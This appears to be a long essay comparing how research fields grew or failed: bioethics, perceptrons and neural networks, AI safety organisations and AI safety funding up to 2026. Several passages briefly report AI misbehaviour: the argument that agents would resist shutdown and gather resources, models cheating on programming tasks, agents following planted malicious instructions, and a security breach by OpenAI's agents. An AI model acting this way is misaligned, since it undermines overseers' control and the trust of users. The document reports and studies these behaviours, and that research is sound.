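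Foundations paid for much of this work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser, who studied bioethics more closely than his other cases, estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, but he isn't certain.

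After the Tuskegee scandal, Congress made ethics review compulsory for much federally funded research on people. It also set up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1978 stated the principles such research should follow. The report's main author, Tom Beauchamp, worked at the Kennedy Institute.

Hospitals set up ethics committees later. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals, only 4.3% had one. That year a presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. In 1988 the main accreditor of American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come before the requirement, which then brought in the remaining hospitals and made it hard for any hospital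 to drop its committee.

Medical schools also changed, though more slowly. In 1972, none of the 94 schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% did by 1984. Beauchamp and James Childress had already written a textbook that the new courses could use.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argues that bioethicists succeeded in America because doctors there had left medical ethics open to others. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. European doctors faced the same new technologies but kept control of medical ethics. The Dutch medical association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and European bioethicists remained minor figures. Europe and America also differed in other ways, such as how they paid for medicine, but the comparison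 is good evidence that scandals and new technology were not enough for bioethicists to succeed.

Bioethics also suggests that a field can keep its posts without results that obviously accumulate. Its scholars have refined their principles and applied them to new cases, but they have no measure, such as the accuracy of a test, by which later researchers can show improvement. But hospitals still need committee members, and medical students still need teachers.

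### The perceptron and the exclusive-or problem

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, used money from the US Navy to build a learning machine called the perceptron. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights. This rule always finds weights that work if such weights exist.

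For some simple tasks they don't. "Exclusive or" means that exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The perceptron must then satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and it must not fire, so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second on, it must fire, so *b* is greater than *t*.
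- With both on, it must not fire, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The second and third conditions together make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are on, and a final unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. A person can choose the weights for this by hand, but Rosenblatt's rule couldn't produce them, because it gave no way to work out which inner unit had caused a mistake.

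Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines in which fixed detectors each look at part of a picture and only the final weights can change. They showed that such a machine can't tell whether the number of dots in a picture is odd unless at least one detector looks at the whole picture. Exclusive or is the smallest case of this. They also showed that if each detector can look at only a fixed number of points, the machine can't tell in general whether a figure is in one piece. For machines that learn in several layers, they had no such proof, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called it an important problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

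### How far the book caused the loss of funding

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most of the damage to the field came before the book appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved into signal processing a few years earlier. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to robotics. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* instead repeats the popular account, in which the book started the first AI winter and cut the funding for neural networks.

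That left Rosenblatt. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. The Navy office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000. The military agency ARPA, later DARPA, could give millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. The Mansfield Amendment, which a colleague blamed, came too late to explain the earlier refusals. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

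These dates don't entirely clear Minsky and Papert. Many of their arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s, and they wrote the book partly because they thought perceptrons were a waste of research money. Olazaran, who calls the book the "last push", argued in 1996 that the official story, in which it had shown neural networks to be a dead end, came from symbolic AI's success in winning money and authority.

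He tells the story persuasively but gives too little weight to the technical problem. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes a simpler explanation, that nobody in the 1960s could work out how to train networks with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt for the Navy, also thought that a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. These were reasonable grounds for funders to refuse to pay for one, but weaker grounds for abandoning cheap theoretical work.

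Minsky later regretted that the book had been too thorough. He said that he and Papert had "finished all of the easy conjectures" and left nothing for students to do.

### The return of neural networks

A few people kept working on neural networks. Stephen Grossberg did so at MIT until 1975, despite what he described as hostility from Minsky and Papert. Widrow's learning rule survived in engineering, where he applied it to antennas and telephone systems.

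In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Paul Werbos and others had worked out versions of it earlier, with little effect. Backpropagation replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the error. The program works backwards from the output, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error.

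The field grew quickly after that. About 1,500 people attended a conference in San Diego in 1987, and a new international society had 3,500 members by 1989. DARPA commissioned a study directed by Widrow, which led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. The agency approved $33 million for 28 months. Its deputy director of research admitted that this was a gamble that large networks would do well on large problems, which the theory couldn't yet show. Because Widrow and Grossberg helped lead the new field, this was a revival rather than a rediscovery by the definition used here.

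Enthusiasm faded again in the 1990s, when other learning methods often did as well with less data and computing. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a large network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using chips designed for video games. Its error rate in that year's main image-recognition contest was about 15%, against 26% for the best rival. They still used backpropagation, but they had far more data and computing power than researchers in 1986. DARPA had been right about large networks but had backed them more than twenty years too early. Much of what the networks needed came from the games industry and the internet.

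### How long technology fields take

Fields often take a long time to get from their first experiments to secure support. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, looked at ten technology fields, including quantum computing, fusion reactors and RNA vaccines. They judged that eight had become self-sustaining, between 5 and 63 years after the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18 years. The two that had not were Drexler's molecular manufacturing and a programme to repair the damage of ageing.

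Snodin and Kinniment call their explanations speculative, and they used different kinds of evidence for different fields. They consider AI established from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and laboratory-grown meat from 2013, when its developers presented a burger to the public. AI also shows that an established field can still lose much of its funding.

DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, depended for about 20 years on one researcher, Ned Seeman. He developed techniques and made impressive structures with no practical use. By the early 2000s, the tools for making and examining these structures had improved enough for many other groups to join. Snodin dates the field's establishment to 2001, partly because the American nanotechnology programme had just begun. Unlike Drexler, who had only a design, Seeman had structures that other laboratories could examine and copy.

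Seeman's success is weak evidence that persistence works, because people who persisted for 20 years and left no field behind are much harder to find. The essay *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026) urges philanthropists to copy Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades, although many of the early experiments barely worked. It presents Weaver as the best scientific philanthropist of all time, so his results are hardly typical and are weak evidence too.

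### Comparison with the failures

Muehlhauser found that people had tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as funding workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. But the programmes that failed had used many of them too. Cybernetics had the Macy conferences and a laboratory, the expert-system researchers held workshops for more than ten years, and the neo-Freudians had training institutes and a journal. The failed programmes also had eminent supporters, and Wiener and Fromm were more famous than anyone in early genetic toxicology. A field may need all of these things, but they explain little about why some fields survived and others failed.

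Outside demand explains more. Chemical companies and hospitals eventually had to use the work of genetic toxicologists and bioethicists, while nobody had to install an ethical governor or certify an expert system. The toxicologists and bioethicists helped create this demand by drafting laws and reports, whereas the researchers who checked expert systems seem mostly to have waited for customers. Those researchers also had no scandal like Tuskegee to persuade legislators. But outside demand isn't essential, because neural network research came back without any law requiring people to use it.

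A field is also more likely to last if its funders benefit from the work. Muehlhauser suggests that neoliberal economics, another of his cases, may have spread mainly because its policies benefited large companies and wealthy people. On a smaller scale, an early mutation test could save a drug company the cost of developing a harmful compound, whereas an ethical governor mostly limited what its owner's robot could do.

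The fields that grew fastest also had many problems that a newcomer could finish. After 1973 every untested chemical was a possible project, and after 1986 anyone with a computer and some data could try backpropagation. In law and economics, which Muehlhauser also studied, one scholar remembered going from an idea to an accepted article within four days. By contrast, a machine at the Biological Computer Laboratory took months to build, and testing Fromm's theory required a research team.

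The fields also differed in how they dealt with neighbouring fields. Genetic toxicologists recruited people from them, and bioethicists moved into a subject that doctors had neglected. Neural-network researchers fought their neighbours and lost, much as the cryonicists and Drexler did, but they recovered once they had a method that other people could run and compare with their own. Their 1988 conference drew 2,200 people. Minsky, who spoke there, joked that everybody seemed to think he was the devil, and he still had serious objections to backpropagation.

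## Closures and changes of direction in present AI safety research

A few people had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for about ten years before a neural network won the image-recognition contest of 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute stopped trying to build an advanced AI and turned to studying the dangers at some point after 2000, though Burden and colleagues could not date the change exactly. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both pictured a future AI as an agent that takes whatever action best serves its goal. Steve Omohundro argued that such an agent would try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns the whole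 Earth into a paperclip factory, is a more drastic version of Wiener's bottle factory.

The early money came mostly from a few rich people. James Martin, a writer on technology, paid for much of FHI's work, and MIRI relied on donors such as the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought in more money. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in grants funded by Musk's 2015 donation. Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, soon became a major funder. In 2016 Stuart Russell, a critic within AI and co-author of its standard textbook, opened a centre at Berkeley with Open Philanthropy's support. The same year, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published a list of safety problems small enough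 for a student to study on existing systems.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for three years, but kept it open for almost nineteen before closing it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he warns is neither complete nor unbiased.

In its first years the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had three paid researchers besides the director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The reinsurance company Amlin later paid £0.9 million for research on what could go wrong if all insurers relied on the same catastrophe models. The funding Sandberg lists for the period before 2016 adds up to a little over £4 million. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million. The donation behind that grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's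 philosophy faculty, to which the institute belonged.

FHI grew to about 40 staff. It paid for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology and gave young researchers two-year posts, so it was a good place to recruit researchers. But a large part of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

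FHI's employment policy made the freeze more damaging. It gave people contracts of two or three years because it found dismissing anyone at Oxford practically impossible. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, and therefore had to keep recruiting to stay the same size. If 40 people have three-year contracts and 30% get extensions, a complete hiring freeze leaves 12 people after three years.

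Sandberg blames slow and rigid administration. The staff once counted 308 emails about one small grant, all sent after the funder and the university had approved it. He also admits that FHI neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. The university has said little in public, so the faculty's reasons are uncertain. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The episode came too late to explain the freeze, but it may have made the institute harder to defend.

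Much of FHI's research moved to other organisations. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The team's founder, Allan Dafoe, went to Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, another early member, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute. Robert Long, who had led a programme on whether AI systems might be sentient, co-founded an organisation devoted to that question. It is harder to tell how much survived of FHI's broader work on humanity's long-term prospects, which did not fit an ordinary department.

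FHI lost access to posts while it still had plenty of money. The Biological Computer Laboratory lost its grants while its department was still willing to give its director an office. A programme can therefore lose either money or posts and keep the other, although the second of the seven conditions treats them together. FHI's framing also failed, but only locally. A British prime minister quoted one of its books at the United Nations while the faculty that controlled its appointments was letting the institute shrink.

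### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, including about $20 million for work on AI. By 1 September the fund said it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022), but some recipients were not paid all they had been awarded.

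On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the FTX Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

One of those grantees, Korbinian Kettnaker, had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The fund had promised him $158,000 for tuition and living costs but had not paid any of it. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He could not find any and left the next day.

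People who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because a bankrupt American company's estate can try to recover certain payments made shortly before the bankruptcy to repay creditors. Howcroft spoke to a lawyer who had been consulted by about a dozen recipients with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. None of the recipients the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. One student believed that hundreds of university students had grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That estimate may be too high, because by June 2022 the fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 to recipients of any kind, although it made more later.

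The largest repayment on record among these organisations came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. According to its *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, Effective Ventures paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money. For most other recipients, the risk of a claim from the estate has probably passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* gives November 2024 as the estate's deadline for new claims, though one recipient pointed out that the estate might still sue under the laws of other countries.

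Only the funding failed here, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Some of the work stopped, including Kettnaker's. Other projects found new funders, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers left. Because of FTX's collapse, Effective Ventures also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly to make the movement more resilient.

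AI safety research still depended on a few donors. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, along with a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. With FTX gone, funding withdrawn by Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, was much harder to replace. Open Philanthropy later announced that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, would leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Its giving in other areas was to keep growing, but the affected grantees had not expected the change.

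### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had helped build the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and Jan Leike, who had earlier worked on AI safety at FHI. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the four years.

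The team's first major result, in December 2023, concerned how people can supervise systems cleverer than themselves. Supervisors will sometimes mark such a system's answers wrongly, and it might learn their mistakes. The researchers imitated this by using a weak model, at about the level of GPT-2, to label examples for training the much stronger GPT-4. With some changes to the training, GPT-4 did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, the model between them. It therefore did better than the model that had labelled its examples, though worse than it could have done with correct labels. Other groups could repeat and extend the experiment, as the condition about accumulating results requires.

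OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

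The company gave two replies. When it broke up the team, it said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. That summer, answering questions from American senators, it wrote that it had always meant the promise to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since the company promised the computing power for work on a problem and mentioned other teams that would contribute. But that problem was the alignment of superintelligence, which is much narrower than everything a company might call safety.

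The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed the project 20 units in total. If the company's capacity then doubled every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the full 20 would be only 2.5% of that. The 2024 letter referred instead to at least 20% of the company's computing resources, which could be a much larger amount but covered a much wider range of work. No outside body has published an audit of either version, and without one the company could fall short of its promise with no clear penalty.

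The team lacked resources even though OpenAI was growing very quickly. A host company's survival is therefore not enough to sustain safety research, because a successful company has more profitable uses for the same chips. The closure ended a group with its own leaders and its own claim on OpenAI's computing power, but the research mostly moved. Leike joined Anthropic to lead work on the same set of problems, and OpenAI continued to publish safety research. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that a model's written reasoning can reveal when it is cheating on programming tasks.

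### The British and American government institutes

Britain announced the world's first state AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own at the same time. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, with different consequences.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Critics saw the change as a retreat, which it was for anyone working on discrimination by AI systems. The government presented it as a clearer statement of what the institute had always been for.

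Later events mostly support the government's reading. There was no announced cut in budget or staff, and in July 2025 the institute and its partners opened a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment was the field's original subject, and a government that wanted to abandon it would be unlikely to fund outside research on it.

There is more evidence of a retreat in the United States. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and received about $10 million from Congress in 2024. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that had shaped the institute's work, and its director left a few weeks later. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners omitted earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and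 fairness, and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

Some of the technical work survived. The centre kept the task of testing models, under voluntary agreements, for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using methods that would have been familiar at the old institute. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. But because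 the centre's job includes promoting American AI, it has more of a motive to publish this comparison than to publish bad news about American models.

Both institutes had to change their framing because the people they answered to had changed. Unlike the Illinois cyberneticists in 1972, they already had working tests that a security ministry could use. Most of their research therefore continued, except work on topics that the new framing left out, such as fairness.

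### Other teams, and a loss of confidence at MIRI

OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that he could have more influence from outside and publish more freely. In February 2026 the company broke up its Mission Alignment team and moved its six or seven members to other work. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation for a fast-moving company. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist".

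Other groups were growing. Google DeepMind's team on the safety of advanced AI reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% since. Together, these increases made the team about 1.9 times its earlier size in less than two years.

MIRI changed direction for a reason that none of the other organisations gave. In 2020 it announced that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said it would put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, because it doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem before companies built dangerously capable systems. MIRI had money, and interest in AI had never been greater, but it did not meet the condition about results, at least in its own judgement. Its leaders began to argue for stopping the technology, rather than moving to an easier programme as Lakatos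 would have expected.

Some of the technical work continued elsewhere under other funding. Most other safety researchers did not share MIRI's pessimism about the whole field and were working on different problems, so its change of direction is weak evidence that the field is degenerating. It does show, though, that a safety programme can end because its members conclude they will not finish in time.

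### Are these closures ordinary turnover?

New organisations often close, so a field that creates many of them will see many closures. If a field has 60 groups and each has a 5% chance of closing in a given year, about three will close each year even if nothing is wrong. Closures also make news more easily than appointments, especially when someone leaves with a complaint. DeepMind's team nearly doubled, for example, but someone who had heard only about the departures from OpenAI would not expect that.

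Sandberg offers a version of this view for FHI. The institute saw itself as a greenhouse, where people could start work on a neglected topic and then hand it over once others took it seriously. By that standard, the governance team's departure in 2021 was a success, even though the faculty's restrictions had provoked it. Sandberg regrets the institute's closure, but he also thinks organisations can outlive their purpose and keep using resources that others need.

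Researchers' careers support the turnover view up to a point. Leopold Aschenbrenner interned at FHI, then helped run the Future Fund, and then worked on the Superalignment team. By the end of May 2024 all three had closed, and he had twice found a new employer. After 1974, researchers leaving the Biological Computer Laboratory had no similar laboratory nearby to join. None of the recent closures yet counts as a lapse, mainly because AI safety researchers have usually been able to find other work in the field.

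But his career also shows how closely connected these employers were. Many groups have depended on the same few donors and companies, whereas the calculation with 60 groups assumes that each closes for its own reasons. The Future Fund had grantees in several countries, and they all lost their money on the same day. If 40 of the 60 groups relied on one funder, the average number of closures might still be three a year, but the field could have very few for ten years and then lose half its groups at once.

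Turnover also does not explain the reasons people gave for leaving. People often leave when a team finishes its work or they get a better offer, but Leike said he left because he disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities. His move kept the research going, but it left OpenAI with fewer senior people whose main job was to object. Similarly, a fairness researcher who leaves a renamed government institute may find a post at a university, but a university usually can't get a company to let it test an unreleased model.

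## Money, posts and results in AI safety research in 2026

The closures of 2024 and 2025 came while spending on AI safety was growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and its total for August alone was $352 million. Such growth may not last, as the Biological Computer Laboratory lost nearly all its grants in under three years.

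### Who pays for the research

Manifund, a website where people request and make grants in public, keeps a list of other funders as well. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because the list counts some money twice and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Five of its entries show where most of the money comes from:

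| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
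| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |

Estimates of AI safety funding in 2025 depend heavily on the definition used. Manifund's figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it adds up two whole funds, one of which also seems to cover other global catastrophes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts its model of future giving from only $220 million for the entire field in 2025, because it counts what it calls strict AI safety.

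The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain of the large ones. The foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including medical research. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes making AI tools safer for young people and preparing for natural disease outbreaks. By November it had not published a list of those grants.

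Governments pay for some research directly. The British institute's alignment fund has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million, though its backers also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for one-year projects on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, now leads a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient gave it $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.

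Universities are mostly recipients in these figures. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, gave about $10 million in 2025 and expected to give $20 million in 2026, but by November it had announced no awards from the three calls for proposals it closed that year. The leading AI companies also have a joint fund, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts at just over $10 million since late 2023. One recipient was the University of Illinois, where von Foerster had his laboratory. The fund now appears to be winding down. None of these figures includes the salaries that universities pay to professors who work on safety.

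The companies may spend as much on their own safety research as the foundations give away, but outsiders can't tell. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document it prepared for investors before selling shares, did not disclose its spending on safety research. Anthropic has published safety's share of the computing power it used for AI research, which was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it had counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

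That percentage allows a rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of it had been for research and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been about $540 million. But a good deal of it went on running Claude for customers. If half was for research, safety's share would be about $270 million in six months, not counting salaries, which is still more than every funder on Manifund's list except Coefficient gave in all of 2025.

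### How much depends on one funder

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the giving on Manifund's list in 2025 and 54% of the giving expected for 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 62%. The Air Force supplied a similar proportion of the Biological Computer Laboratory's grants, 15 out of 25, though this compares a single laboratory with a whole field. If Coefficient left and the other funders gave as much as expected, they would still give about $850 million, more than all the funders on the list gave in 2025. The field could survive Coefficient's departure in some form, but many groups would close before they found new funders. The share of funding that comes from AI companies cannot be calculated without the companies' own accounts.

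Suppose a research group has one funder, which has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. The chance that the funder stays for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the group has three such funders and they act independently, the chance that all three leave within ten years is (1 − 0.35)³, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 72%.

Now suppose half of the risk is shared. Each year there is a 5% chance of an event, such as a crash in the value of AI companies, that makes all three funders withdraw together. Each funder also has a separate risk of about 5.3%, which keeps its total annual risk at 10%. The chance of avoiding the shared event for ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it is avoided, the chance that at least one funder remains is 93%. The overall chance is about 0.60 × 0.93, or 56%. If all of the risk is shared, the chance is 35%, the same as with one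 funder. Even 72% may be too optimistic, because the remaining funder might not be able to pay for everything the other two supported.

### Why the funders are not independent

Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic early. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, so that any large gain would go to philanthropy. An estimate later that year put the stake at $500 million, a small part of a fortune of about $21 billion that came largely from Facebook. Coefficient's current giving therefore depends less on Anthropic than the early investment might suggest. It still depends on technology shares, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI.

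The money still to come is tied much more closely to AI companies. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. Only some of this will go to AI safety, and many employees who might also give cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its 26% stake in OpenAI, which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued at around $130 billion.

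PierreChuzeville's model includes only two sources of funding, the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation. In its base case, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 amount. The 2027 figure already looks too low, since Coefficient alone expected to commit more than twice as much in 2026, although Coefficient uses a broader definition. The model is more useful for showing that both sources depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

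Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, an outside group that helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents and is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Her argument applies better to the expected donations than to Redwood's grant, which came mainly from an older fortune. But if Anthropic's founders fund Redwood in the future, Redwood will need to publish unwelcome findings about the company that made its donors rich.

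The effect of any fall in AI companies' value would also depend on its cause. If their technology disappoints, there will be less money for safety research but probably also less need for it. If a serious accident frightens investors, the money could disappear when the research is most needed.

A funder close to a company can also shrink when the company reorganises. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the reported expenses of OpenAI's original nonprofit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Most of the research probably continued in the business, but the nonprofit had little left to spend on other people's work.

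Some funders have tried to reduce these ties. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in a for-profit AI company, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Research groups can also reduce their own risk by taking money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers. However, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, nearly as much as Tallinn's $34 million, so a group with money from both that fund and Coefficient may be relying on Moskovitz for both.

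Decisions about grants are concentrated too. *We’re Urgently Scaling* names staff time as the main limit on Coefficient's impact, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the money donors want to give is delayed because there are so few advisers. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, or about $23 million in grants per person in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This arrangement is less fragile than the Illinois laboratory's dependence on two Air Force officials, but a research agenda that these few dozen people find unconvincing has few other sources of funding.

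### Researchers and conference papers

About 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, such as studying how governments should regulate AI. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. What counts as AI safety work is again debatable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* includes 25 full-time staff at CFI, but a CFI researcher commented on the analysis that the staff there work on a very broad range of governance, ethics and humanities topics. The total for 2026 is probably higher, since funding may have tripled between 2025 and 2026.

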